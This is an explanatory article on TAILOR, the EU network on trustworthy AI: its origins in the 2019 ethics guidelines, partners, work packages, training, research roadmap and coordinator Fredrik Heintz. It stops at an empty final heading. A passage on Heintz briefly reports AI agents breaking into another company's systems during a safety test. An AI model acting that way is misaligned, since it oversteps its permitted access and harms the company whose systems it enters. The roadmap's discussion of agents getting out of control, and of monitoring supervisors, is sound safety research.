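# TAILOR, the European network on trustworthy AI, and Fredrik Heintz, who coordinated it

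## What TAILOR was and why the EU funded it

TAILOR, in full "Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization", was a European network of research groups that worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. Fredrik Heintz, an AI researcher at Linköping University in Sweden, coordinated it. The European Union funded it under grant agreement 952215 of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The network had 54 partners and received 12 million euros from the EU, according to the project record of the University of Bologna, one of the partners. Divided evenly, that is about 222,000 euros per partner, or some 55,000 euros a year over four years, though the real shares were uneven. Funding on this scale could help existing groups work together, but it could not build many new ones.

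The project ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, the dates given in VUB's *H2020*, the record of a partner university in Brussels. Heintz's opening slides, TAILOR (2020), instead give a planned duration of 36 months, and Bologna's record has the matching end date of 31 August 2023. The *TAILOR* page on AIoD, the EU's AI-on-demand platform, also has the start wrong by a year. The four-year run fits the project's schedule, since the team planned the second version of TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI* for month 46, which is June 2024. The pandemic may explain the extra year, since it kept the partners from meeting in person for the first 18 months.

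### The guidelines of 2019

In April 2018 the European Commission published a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, with three aims: to increase investment in AI, prepare for its social and economic effects, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework. The EU funded TAILOR as part of the first aim, and the network's focus on trustworthy AI came from the third.

For the ethical part, the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, including Heintz. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is an account of the group's work by its coordinator at the Commission. The group published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and released the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019.

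The group defined Trustworthy AI as lawful (complying with all applicable laws), ethical (adhering to ethical principles and values), and robust, both technically and socially. It included robustness because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. The draft had combined law and ethics into one component, but the group separated them after commenters objected that the text confused legal duties with voluntary ones.

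Beneath this definition the group set four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and from these it derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which covers traceability and explanations of what a system does
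- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability, including audits and redress for people whom a system has harmed

A final chapter turns the requirements into questions that developers can put to themselves about a particular system.

TAILOR adopted most of this list as its research programme. According to CLAIRE, a European association of AI laboratories, the network was to work on explainability, safety, fairness, accountability together with reproducibility, privacy, and sustainability. These correspond roughly to six of the seven requirements. The missing one is human agency and oversight, although the applicants promised systems "respectful of human agency" in their statement of purpose.

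### "Ethics washing" and the reply

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines within a day of their release. In an op-ed for *Der Tagesspiegel*, with long extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, also quotes him as saying that the legal anchoring in European fundamental values was excellent and the first selection of principles at least acceptable.

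Metzinger's main charge was "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies, and sometimes governments, cultivate debates about ethics to delay binding law. His evidence was what happened to the group's "red lines". He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the task of listing things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Klöver and Fanta interviewed him and other members for *No red lines*. The list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives pressed the group to drop the term "red lines", and neither it nor the word "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who also sat on the group, described the same pressure. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies, three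 came from trade associations, and four were experts in ethics.

Metzinger's second objection applies more directly to TAILOR. He thought the idea of trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that a robust and reliable system would just make a dishonest government or company more effective at behaving badly.

Smuha replied that the guidelines were non-binding because the Commission had asked for non-binding ones, and that an expert group has no power to make law anyway. She said nobody had declared a pause on new regulation. In June 2019 the same group delivered a second report, on policy and investment, that urged the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, audits and prior oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, and no member, including Metzinger,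 used the right to file a dissenting opinion. On the conceptual point, she replied that the group had added a paragraph to the final version to make clear that trustworthiness concerns a system's whole setting, including the people who build and use it.

The appeal to consensus is weaker than it looks, because a rule that stops any one camp from imposing its text also lets a large camp hold out against strong language, as Metzinger and Pachl describe. Smuha is more convincing when she says that the sharpest disputes often cut across the camps. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or develop a morality of their own. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote.

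Her best argument was that binding rules could still follow, and they did. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which kept trustworthiness as the goal and proposed that high-risk AI should pass a conformity check before anyone sells it in Europe. Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, assessed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought the checks were the paper's strongest proposal, but objected that the Commission wanted them only for high-risk sectors, when harmful uses can occur in any sector and risks change over time. They supported the Commission's plan for a European "ecosystem of excellence" in AI, but complained that it had ignored the expert group's call for 720 professorships in AI ethics.

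The AI Act later made checks of this kind law, so the guidelines did not replace regulation in the end. It is harder to tell whether they delayed it. Molavi Vasse'i (2019) replied directly to Smuha in the same journal with *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which she subtitled "A Procrastination of Effective Law Enforcement". Her claim is consistent with the law arriving years later.

The exchange over the concept pointed to a limit on what TAILOR's research could deliver. If trustworthiness belongs to people and institutions as well as to software, better algorithms can supply only part of it. In his 2020 slides, Heintz repeated the formula "lawful, ethical and robust" and promised "scientific and technical foundations", a narrower goal than trustworthy AI itself.

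### The call for networks of excellence

The White Paper came too late to shape TAILOR's application. The Commission had opened the competition on 9 July 2019 and closed it on 13 November, according to *ROBOTICS & AI in H2020*, a set of slides by Huet, a Commission official. CORDIS, the EU's public database of the research it funds, lists the competition, ICT-48-2020, under the title *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*.

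In EU usage, a network of excellence is a project that links existing research groups instead of founding a new institute. Members stay at their own universities and companies but share a research plan, exchange staff and students, and try to act as one body in dealings with outsiders. Staff at CERN (2019), the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, summarised the terms in an outline for a possible bid. The Commission would give up to four networks about 12 million euros each. Leading figures from major research centres should drive each network, with strong involvement from industry, and the result should be a shared facility and a highly visible "virtual laboratory". A separate, smaller grant would pay for a project to coordinate the networks.

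The Commission gave two reasons for the funding. The first, in the wording of the call reproduced by Ideal-ist, was strategic autonomy. AI would underpin most professional and private activity, and the Commission did not want Europe to depend on others for it. The second was that Europe had world-class AI researchers, but their capacity was scattered and had to "reach a critical mass through tighter networks", according to the copy of the call at CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre. The Commission hoped that the best teams, once joined, would solve problems that kept AI out of practical use, and that Europe would become more attractive to scientists.

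TAILOR's applicants accepted the Commission's diagnosis and extended it. Their project description on CORDIS repeated the complaint about divisions between institutions and countries, describing research groups that worked alone or in small networks. The *TAILOR* page of ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, adds a division between disciplines. Researchers in machine learning, optimisation and machine reasoning all worked on some aspect of trustworthy AI, but they formed mostly separate communities. A network could in principle address both kinds of division, and this was a good part of TAILOR's case for funding. The applicants asserted the fragmentation but did not measure it, for instance by counting how often researchers from different fields or countries published together.

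In March 2020, the Commission announced that it had selected four networks (TAILOR, AI4Media, ELISE and HumanE-AI-Net) and the support project VISION. Linköping University (2020) put the total budget at 50 million euros.

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, contributed heavily to this outcome. ZHAW describes TAILOR as "a proud brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative". According to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and a TAILOR partner, CLAIRE members coordinated four of the five winning proposals, all except ELISE. Heintz belonged to CLAIRE's extended core team, and Holger Hoos of Leiden University, one of CLAIRE's leaders, coordinated VISION. CLAIRE counted 88 of its members in TAILOR's consortium, more than the number of partners, presumably because one university can house several member laboratories. These accounts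 agree with one another, though they all come from institutions with a stake in the story. They establish that people from CLAIRE started and led the bid, but not that the association designed it.

### Learning, optimisation and reasoning

The three disciplines in TAILOR's name stand for three ways of getting a computer to a useful answer.

**Learning** means fitting a model to data. A spam filter, for example, receives thousands of messages that users have marked as spam or not, and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match those labels, so nobody has to write down what spam looks like. It can then sort new messages, but it may be hard to tell why it rejected a particular one.

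**Optimisation** means searching for the best option under constraints. For example, a parcel company with one van and eighty addresses wants the shortest route that reaches every customer in the promised hour. The program compares possible routes, discards those that miss a promised hour, and keeps the shortest it can find. The route is only as good as the stated goal, so it won't include a break for the driver unless someone specifies one.

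**Reasoning** means drawing conclusions from explicit knowledge. Suppose a pharmacy's program stores the facts that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that a certain customer is allergic to penicillins, and a rule against dispensing a drug to anyone allergic to its class. The program can conclude that the customer must not have amoxicillin. Anyone can check each step, but the program cannot reach a conclusion if a fact or rule it needs is missing.

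A hospital could combine learning, optimisation and reasoning to plan its staff roster. A learned model predicts how many patients will arrive each day of the coming week, an optimiser assigns nurses to shifts at the lowest cost, and a reasoning component checks the plan against labour law and can identify any rule it breaks.

TAILOR was founded on the claim that trustworthy AI requires combining learning, optimisation and reasoning. In the project's objective on CORDIS, the applicants wrote that trustworthiness still required a great deal of basic research, and that integrating the three was "the only way to achieve this", because none of them would be enough alone. Even if that is right, a system that combines all three might still not be trustworthy.

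The partners repeated the claim in their first progress report, CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, which covers the period up to February 2022, and explained their reasoning further. They asked how a radiologist can trust a system that analyses medical images, or how a passenger can trust a self-driving car. They attributed part of the distrust directly to the heavy use of "black-box" methods, which work from data alone and whose inner workings people cannot follow. They proposed bringing back AI's other methods, including symbolic methods (which work with explicit rules and facts) and planning.

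By April 2024, a few months before the project ended, Heintz had become more careful. He wrote in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Heintz, 2024), his slides for a talk, that the foundations of trustworthy AI "will most likely require" integrating data-driven learning with knowledge-driven reasoning. That sentence no longer includes "only" or mentions optimisation, though optimisation remains in the slide on the project's vision.

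The partners pursued the claim through a research and innovation roadmap, five basic research programmes, a Connectivity Fund for visits and joint projects, and network activities such as staff exchanges, training and joint supervision of doctoral students.

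## Who took part, how TAILOR was steered, and who led it

### The partners

TAILOR had 54 partners from 20 countries, and around 100 other laboratories had joined as network members by February 2022, according to the partners' progress report on CORDIS. There were just over 60 network members at the start. They could take part in joint activities and apply to the Connectivity Fund.

In TAILOR's opening slides, Heintz sorted the 54 partners by role:

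- 23 core partners. Sixteen were universities, among them Linköping, Leuven, Leiden, Bologna, Bristol, Oxford and Freiburg. The other seven were research organisations, such as Italy's National Research Council (CNR), Inria and CNRS in France, and DFKI in Germany.
- 21 further research partners, including the universities of Delft, Aachen and Basel, Imperial College London, and the applied research organisations Fraunhofer (Germany) and TNO (Netherlands).
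- 10 industry partners: Volkswagen, the car parts makers Bosch and ZF, the engineering company ABB, Philips, the French electricity company EDF, the IT firms Tieto and Engineering, the Luxembourg Institute of Health, and CBS, the Dutch statistics office.

The last two are public bodies, so eight of the 54 partners were companies. That is a modest share, given that the Commission had asked for strong industry involvement. Heintz does not define "core partner" in his slides, but the core group clearly had the larger role at the start, since all twelve organisers of TAILOR's first workshop came from it.

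Germany and Italy had eight partners each, and France and the Netherlands six each, so these four countries accounted for more than half of the consortium. Only five partners came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004: two from the Czech Republic and one each from Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. That is a narrow base for a project meant to overcome divisions between countries, though it may reflect where the large AI groups were. A laboratory elsewhere could take part more easily as a network member than as a partner.

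The official project record, CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, lists 59 organisations (a coordinator and 58 participants). The total is 54 without the five linked third parties, which are organisations that have a legal tie to a partner, do part of the work and may receive money for it, but did not sign the grant agreement. One is in Nancy, one in Rennes, one in Montpellier and two in Bratislava. The one in Nancy and one of those in Bratislava left before the project ended.

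DFKI has another list, which includes Airbus and comes to 55 when DFKI is counted. Airbus does not appear in Heintz's slides of September 2020, so it probably dropped out between the Commission's decision in March and the start of the project.

### The assembly, the coordinator and the work packages

TAILOR's General Assembly set up the editorial board for the roadmap at its first meeting, according to AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024), a notice on the website of the EU's AI-on-demand platform. It is unclear from the public documents how the assembly voted, what else it decided, or whether TAILOR also had a management or advisory board. Linköping University was the coordinator, a role that is much the same in every Horizon 2020 project. The coordinator submits the reports, deals with the Commission and passes the money on to the partners.

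The work itself took place in work packages, the numbered parts of an EU project, each with its own tasks and reports. Five of them formed the basic research programmes. One dealt with trustworthiness itself, and the other four with ways of integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning:

- Paradigms: common formal languages in which a system can both learn and reason.
- Acting: how a system decides, and learns, what to do.
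- Social context: how systems learn and reason among other agents, including people.
- AutoAI: automating the design of AI systems, so that users without expert knowledge can build good ones.

DFKI said it would lead the work package on industry. Its task was to bring the research centres together with companies and public bodies in sectors such as cars, health care and energy, agree on shared research questions, and test ways of moving results into practice, such as transfer laboratories and joint doctoral programmes.

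The best clue to who led the work packages on the research themes is the programme of TAILOR's first workshop, on 4 and 5 September 2020, where five researchers each ran the session on one theme. Heintz did not state in his slides that these five also led the work packages, but they probably did. TAILOR (2021), the news page of the network collaboration work package, shows that Peter Flach and Kacper Sokol of the University of Bristol ran its events and that Flach was the contact for its doctoral curriculum.

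| Work package | Leader | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2, roadmap | Not established | An editorial board wrote the text |
| 3, trustworthiness | Probably Fosca Giannotti, CNR | Ran the workshop session |
| 4, paradigms | Probably Luc De Raedt, KU Leuven | Ran the workshop session |
| 5, acting | Probably Hector Geffner, Pompeu Fabra University, Barcelona | Ran the workshop session |
| 6, social context | Probably Ana Paiva, University of Lisbon | Ran the workshop session |
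| 7, AutoAI | Probably Holger Hoos, Leiden University | Ran the workshop session |
| Industry | DFKI | DFKI's own statement |
| 9, network collaboration | Probably Peter Flach, University of Bristol | Ran events and answered enquiries |
| Connectivity Fund | Not established | The fund had a scientific board |

The numbers 5 and 6 follow from the draft of TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, which lists the themes in the order of the work packages.

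The working site of TAILOR's work package 4 gives some idea of what a theme group did. It has 21 dated entries from January 2021 to July 2023. Seven are meetings of a taskforce on challenges and benchmarks, which are shared test problems for comparing methods. One workshop was about WebCrow, a benchmark in which programs solve crossword puzzles, and an invited lecture presented Nook, a system that plays bridge. Crosswords suit the theme because a solver needs broad knowledge of language to guess the answers and strict reasoning to make them fit the grid. The group met regularly, but apparently seldom with the groups working on other themes, since only one entry, from June 2023, is a joint workshop with another work package.

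### Publications and the pandemic

Reviewers accepted 36 of the 49 submissions to the first workshop. The partners then worked together only online until early 2022. In their progress report, they counted more than 100 scientific articles in those 18 months, more than 50 of them at top-level ("A-level") venues. They also organised or co-organised at least five conferences.

More than 14 of the articles, about one in seven, had authors from two or more partners. Most of the output therefore came from single partners, who might have done the same work without a network. The share of joint articles is the most informative figure in the report, and it is low for a project meant to connect separate groups.

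The figure is hard to interpret. An article often takes a year or more from first idea to publication, so many of those from the first 18 months must have begun before TAILOR did, and the partners could not visit each other. On the other hand, some partners are close neighbours. CNR and the University of Pisa both have AI researchers in Pisa, for example, and an article by one researcher from each would count as a collaboration between partners. The figure also has no baseline from before 2020, so it can't show whether TAILOR made a difference.

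The University of Freiburg's project page lists a higher total of more than 190 publications, but gives no date for it and no count of joint articles, so the total cannot show whether collaboration increased once travel resumed.

The Freiburg lab reports that it worked on "AutoML in the Wild", helping people who have data and know what they want to predict, but do not know which kind of neural network to use or how to configure it. It published four papers with other TAILOR partners on benchmarks that reduce the time and resources needed to compare AutoML methods. Another paper showed how such a method can start its search from what an expert user already knows. The lab's workshops, talks and online course reached more than 2,000 people, and its software had over 4,000 downloads a day. This is the lab's own account, but it is evidence of joint work and of tools that people used.

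### The Connectivity Fund

The Connectivity Fund paid for research visits and workshops. According to TAILOR's page on the fund, *Visit AI Labs across Europe*, a visit could last one to twelve months and had to be between a laboratory in TAILOR and one outside it, in either direction. Either side could host a workshop, but the fund paid only for participants from outside TAILOR.

Applicants to the fund had to live in Europe, show that they were active in AI research, for example through publications, and have an invitation from the host. The deadlines each year were 15 March, 15 July and 15 November, according to the European Commission's *Call for applications*. The fund gave preference to visits that helped young researchers gain experience in strong laboratories, and ideally also brought in new expertise or connected TAILOR with other European AI initiatives. Workshops could address a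 major problem in AI or be used to organise a quick response to an unexpected development.

These rules made the fund a way to widen the network. A doctoral student in Leiden could not use it to spend three months in Bristol, because both universities were partners, so it did little for the kind of collaboration that the count of joint articles measures. The partners wrote in their progress report that they expected the fund to become "even more attractive" if the pandemic did not return, which suggests demand had been low.

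AI4Europe's *New projects funded by TAILOR Connectivity Fund* (2022) announced an April 2022 round of grants to doctoral students and other researchers. The fund's last deadline was 30 April 2024, four months before the project ended, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*. The calls and notices do not include the size of the fund, the usual size of a grant or the total number of awards, so it is impossible to judge how much of the 12 million euros reached people outside the consortium.

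### Doctoral training and summer schools

Work package 9, on network collaboration, was responsible for training. Its team surveyed the AI courses the partners already offered, as a first step towards a common doctoral curriculum, and held an online workshop on digital research tools in September 2021. Flach and Sokol also built "You Only Write Thrice", a demonstration of a publishing method in which an author generates a document, slides and an executable notebook from one set of source files.

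The summer schools were the largest part of the programme. TAILOR's published plan for the work package was to hold them in Bologna, Barcelona and Lancaster, but the pandemic moved the first one online, on 23 and 24 September 2021. It consisted of six lectures, each under two hours, listed in AI4Europe's *1st TAILOR Summer School*. Heintz and Giannotti introduced trustworthy AI, and other lectures covered discrimination and fairness, the transparency of machine learning, neuro-symbolic AI (which combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as logic), and automated planning.

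The second school took place in Barcelona in June 2022, alongside the Advanced Course on AI, which the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) has run since 1985. The following year the organisers joined to run a new event in Ljubljana, the European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI). ESSAI (2023) advertised more than 30 courses and tutorials in seven parallel tracks, and named TAILOR's school as one of its two immediate predecessors. The fourth and last TAILOR school was part of ESSAI in Athens in July 2024, which had 30 courses of five 90-minute sessions each, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *2nd European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI 2024)*.

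Within three years, a two-day online event had become part of a large European school. Some of that growth came from partnering with a school already more than 35 years old, but the partnership gave TAILOR's training a host that did not depend on the project's own grant.

### The Handbook of Trustworthy AI

The Handbook is an online encyclopedia of terms and the main reference work from work package 3. Francesca Pratesi of CNR explained the need for it in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*. Privacy and security were fairly mature fields, she said, while explainability and sustainability were newer, and researchers lacked common terms and definitions. The team wanted a shared language, starting from existing definitions where it could. The Handbook would offer beginners summaries and examples, and specialists further reading and the chance to contribute.

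The Handbook has a chapter for each of the six dimensions of trustworthiness that TAILOR studied. According to the *Handbook of Trustworthy AI* page from Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics, each chapter begins with a plain explanation of the dimension and why it matters. The chapter then classifies the problems within that dimension, adds guidelines if the field has settled on any, and ends with the main challenges, solutions and recent research. An alphabetical index links every term to a short definition and to the longer discussion.

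The first version was due in June 2022. In the later version, which dates from April 2024 or later, TAILOR acknowledged that the book deals more with post-hoc explanations than with transparency. A post-hoc explanation is constructed after a system has produced its answer. For instance, a bank might use a second program to estimate which facts about a customer contributed most to a refusal of credit. A transparent system is one that people can follow directly. Although the partners complained about black-box methods, their book deals more with explaining them than with replacing them, which probably reflects the research at the time.

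### Fredrik Heintz

Heintz received his doctorate from Linköping in 2009 and became professor of computer science there in September 2021, a year into TAILOR. His Linköping University staff page, *Fredrik Heintz*, lists his fields as trustworthy AI, autonomous systems, stream reasoning, and the overlap between knowledge representation and machine learning. Stream reasoning means drawing conclusions continuously from data as it arrives, such as a drone's sensor readings. It requires connecting raw data to explicit knowledge, so TAILOR's thesis was close to his research.

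Heintz already had experience of running a large programme when he applied for the grant. From 2015 to 2025 he directed the graduate school of the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a Swedish research programme, and built it up to more than 450 doctoral students. He also chaired the Swedish AI Society. WASP reports that he believes these two posts led to his appointment to the High-Level Expert Group in 2018, and describes him as Sweden's representative in the group. He has said that researchers who want influence in the EU must adapt to its processes and always be available to give input at short notice.

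In 2023, while TAILOR was still running, Heintz also became coordinator of TrustLLM, a project with 7 million euros from the EU to develop and train "trustworthy and factual" large language models from scratch. That December, the Swedish government appointed him to its AI Commission, led by the industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg (Linköping University, 2023). The commission published a roadmap for AI in Sweden in 2024. TrustLLM was an interesting choice for Heintz because he had argued that learning from data would not be enough, and large language models are the most prominent product of that approach. The project need not contradict TAILOR's thesis, but it moved his work towards the systems people were using.

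Heintz's responsibilities have grown since TAILOR ended. He became co-director of WASP as a whole in January 2025 and was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 he became director of two new national centres, RESIST, on protecting AI systems from cyberattacks, and CHASS, on drone swarms, each with 60 million Swedish kronor. In July 2026, his lab announced his appointment to the AI Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (Reasoning and Learning Lab, *News & Publications*, 2026).

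Heintz is less worried about human extinction than some heads of AI companies are. *Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Söderlund, 2026), an article on the Swedish news site Dagens PS, reported his view in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a safety test and both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. Heintz judged the existential risk to be low but said it could not be excluded. He thought the unpredictability of some models was a reason to worry. In his view, the big problem was that outsiders have very little insight into the systems and too few third parties evaluate them, and more outside evaluation would improve transparency and understanding.

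That recommendation does not depend on his estimate of the risk. Outside evaluators can help confirm that the danger is low, and they might notice if it is higher than he thinks. The recommendation also implies some caution about his estimate, because anyone outside the companies has to make one with the limited insight he complains about.

On 2 December 2026, the Swedish Research Council and the innovation agency Vinnova chose Linköping to host the Robotics Institute of Sweden, with Heintz as leader. The institute will receive 425 million kronor over five years, with a possible five-year extension, according to Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026). At about 11 kronor to the euro, that is roughly three times what TAILOR received for 54 institutions across Europe. The new funding is for eight Swedish universities and a number of strategic partners.

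The aim is to build robots that notice when something is about to go wrong and recover. Heintz said that robots can now learn new tasks instead of following a fixed program, but that they are not yet reliable "because they don't know when they're wrong". This is especially hard to fix where training data is scarce, so the partners will provide real test sites, including underground mines, dense forests and active construction sites. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences will study how robots change work, who is responsible when one fails, and how to apply the AI Act.

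## The research roadmap and how it has aged

TAILOR's Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap set out the research that trustworthy AI would need between 2022 and 2030. According to CORDIS, the partners had three aims: to strengthen the network of research centres, to turn the scientific foundations into technical requirements that industry could adopt, and to find ways for researchers, companies, governments and community groups to work together.

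### How the partners wrote it

TAILOR's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) names Michela Milano and Marc Schoenauer as the main authors. Milano is at the University of Bologna and Schoenauer at Inria, which led the work package on the roadmap. The team read existing European plans for AI research and then sent a questionnaire to an extended editorial board. The board included the leaders of all the research and innovation work packages, but the answers were "too scarce to build a complete roadmap", according to TAILOR's draft. Meetings worked better, with each of the five research work packages discussing the roadmap at one of its own workshops. The Bologna team combined the results with those of three workshops on particular sectors.

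More than 80 people discussed the first draft in February 2022, and their comments led to several important changes. In June, TAILOR asked its members for further comments and invited other European AI projects to contribute to version 2. Linköping University (2022) announced the roadmap on 30 September.

The draft acknowledged that its priorities and timing were "not yet perfect" and promised a clear plan in the second and final version. It is unclear whether that version appeared. AI4Europe still described the roadmap as the first version on 11 December 2024, more than three months after the project ended, though it may have copied an older text. If there was no second version, the roadmap never got its timetable and the outside projects never got their chance to contribute.

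### The Theme Development Workshops

A Theme Development Workshop is a meeting of researchers, companies and public bodies to identify the AI research needs of one sector. TAILOR agreed in December 2020 to run a joint series with CLAIRE, VISION and HumanE-AI-Net. In total, 180 experts took part in the first three workshops, whose findings make up a chapter of the draft.

The first Theme Development Workshop, on 7 and 9 September 2021, covered the public sector (Balzert-Walter, Bomhof and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the key findings from the Theme Development Workshop*). Participants thought certification would be crucial to public acceptance of AI and suggested a register of algorithms.

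*Report on the key findings from the Theme Development Workshop “Future Mobility”* (Balzert-Walter, Kiefer and Slusallek, 2022) covers a workshop on transport held on 28 October 2021. The experts there argued that a self-driving car should be allowed to break traffic rules in an emergency, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a child, but recognised that this would make certification much harder. An inspector would have to judge whether the car breaks the rules at the right moments, as well as check that it otherwise obeys them.

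The healthcare workshop followed on 16 December 2021 (Kiefer, Hoppstädter and Slusallek, 2022). Its participants identified rare diseases as a problem for which machine learning needs help from reasoning. The data cover few patients but include many measurements of each, so a purely data-driven model can easily find patterns that are due to chance. Existing medical knowledge, such as which proteins interact, could help rule those out.

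Only the healthcare finding directly supports TAILOR's thesis about integration. In the other two sectors, much of what the experts wanted was certification, shared data, training and clear responsibility, which better algorithms alone cannot provide.

Later workshops covered manufacturing, bias and disinformation, and energy and sustainability, according to CLAIRE's *Theme Development Workshops*. TAILOR's *Report from TDW “AI for Future Energy & Sustainability”* (2023) dates the energy workshop to 23 February 2023, so its findings came too late for the first version of the roadmap.

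### Six dimensions of trustworthiness

The draft lists the expert group's seven requirements and says it will discuss each in turn, but it covers only the six dimensions in TAILOR's research programme, so human agency and oversight has no chapter of its own. Parts of the topic appear elsewhere, where the draft calls for people to keep responsibility for decisions that a machine has helped with, and for human oversight of systems that act autonomously. But oversight has no research agenda of its own, which might have included how to tell whether a busy official would notice a wrong recommendation.

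For each dimension, the roadmap called for methods to assess whether an existing system complies with the guidelines, repair it if it does not, and design new systems that comply from the start. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, for example, an assessment would compare its decisions for different social groups. A repair might correct the training data or the model, and a new design would include fairness as a constraint.

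Even the assessment is difficult. If the bank refuses more applicants from one ethnic group, the cause might be discrimination, a difference in income, or an income gap that itself results from discrimination. Correlations cannot distinguish these cases, so the roadmap called for more research on learning causes from data. Existing methods had trouble with thousands of variables and with hidden factors that influence both the supposed cause and the effect.

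People also disagree about what counts as fair. Heintz told Linköping University that justice could mean giving everyone an equal share, or giving people what they need to reach the same level, and that philosophers have debated it for hundreds of years. A technical method can test for either kind of fairness, but only after someone has chosen which definition to use.

The dimensions can also conflict. Adding random noise to personal data, for example, protects privacy but can make a model less accurate and its results harder to interpret. The roadmap calls for researchers to measure these effects, including the effect on fairness, instead of treating privacy separately.

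### Four ways to integrate learning and reasoning

The case for integrating learning and reasoning was that they have opposite weaknesses. Besides the black-box problem, learning needs large amounts of data, which are not always available, and is poorly suited to complex reasoning, according to Leiden University's project page. Explicit knowledge is easier to follow, but it is hard to formalize and even harder to acquire.

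The first of the roadmap's four integration themes, on paradigms and representations, includes neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic or rules. For example, a neural network that reads handwritten receipts may be unable to distinguish a 1 from a 7 by shape alone. Adding the rule that the items must sum to the total can often determine the right digit.

TAILOR's draft describes three promising kinds of neuro-symbolic system: neural networks that use logical rules as background knowledge, learned models tied to optimisation programs, and systems that build networks of facts from text or combine language with images. It was still an open question whether all three could share one universal representation or neural networks and symbols should each keep their own.

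The roadmap discusses loss of control most directly under the theme of deciding how to act. It warns that giving an agent the ability to choose its own behaviour "carries significant risks of the agent getting out-of-control". Its main answer is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets a stated safety requirement. It also acknowledges that Europe was weak in reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), apart from DeepMind in the UK.

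For social contexts, the roadmap called for agents that can model the beliefs and goals of others, negotiate, and judge which agents they can trust enough to learn from. For AutoAI, it proposed a "supervisor" that monitors a working AI system, adjusts it when conditions change, and calls in a human expert when it cannot keep the system safe.

### Predict-and-optimise, a worked example

Predict-and-optimise, one of the techniques in the draft, illustrates what integration can add. A delivery company often has to choose a route before it knows the traffic. Usually, a learned model first forecasts the cost of each route, and a separate optimiser then picks the cheapest. With predict-and-optimise, the company trains the model to produce good choices instead of accurate forecasts.

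Suppose there are two routes, which truly cost 10 and 12, and two competing forecasts:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Squared error | Route chosen | Loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 12 | | | |
| Forecast A | 11.5 | 11 | 3.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 15 | 34 | 1 | 0 |

The squared error is the sum of the squared mistakes, which is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 for A and 5² + 3² = 34 for B. By this measure A is more than ten times better. But A puts the routes in the wrong order, so the company takes route 2 and pays 12 instead of 10. B is far off on both costs but gets the order right, so the company takes route 1 and pays 10.

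Training the model on the loss from the solver's choice requires running the solver during training. The model makes a forecast, the solver picks a route, and the training program compares the true cost of that route with the true cost of the best one, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. What the model learns depends on the solver, because it learns only from mistakes that change the solver's choice.

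Training usually relies on how the loss changes when a forecast changes slightly, but here a slight change usually leaves the chosen route, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A widely used remedy is SPO+, a substitute loss devised by Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas. It gives the solver twice the forecast minus the true cost. For forecast A, this is 13 for route 1 (23 − 10) and 10 for route 2 (22 − 12). The solver picks route 2 when it should pick route 1, so training lowers the forecast for route 1 and raises the one for route 2. If each moves by 1, the new forecasts are 10.5 and 12, and the company takes the right route.

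The method has drawbacks. The solver may have to run thousands of times during training, which is slow when each run is a hard problem. A model that is only good at one choice may also fail at another. If a third route opens at a known cost of 8, a company using forecast A will take it, but a company using forecast B will still choose route 1, which it expects to cost 5, and will pay 2 more than it needed to. Forecast B would also be useless for telling a customer what the delivery will cost. Closer integration can therefore improve a decision while making the forecast behind it less trustworthy.

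### Foundation models and the recommendations

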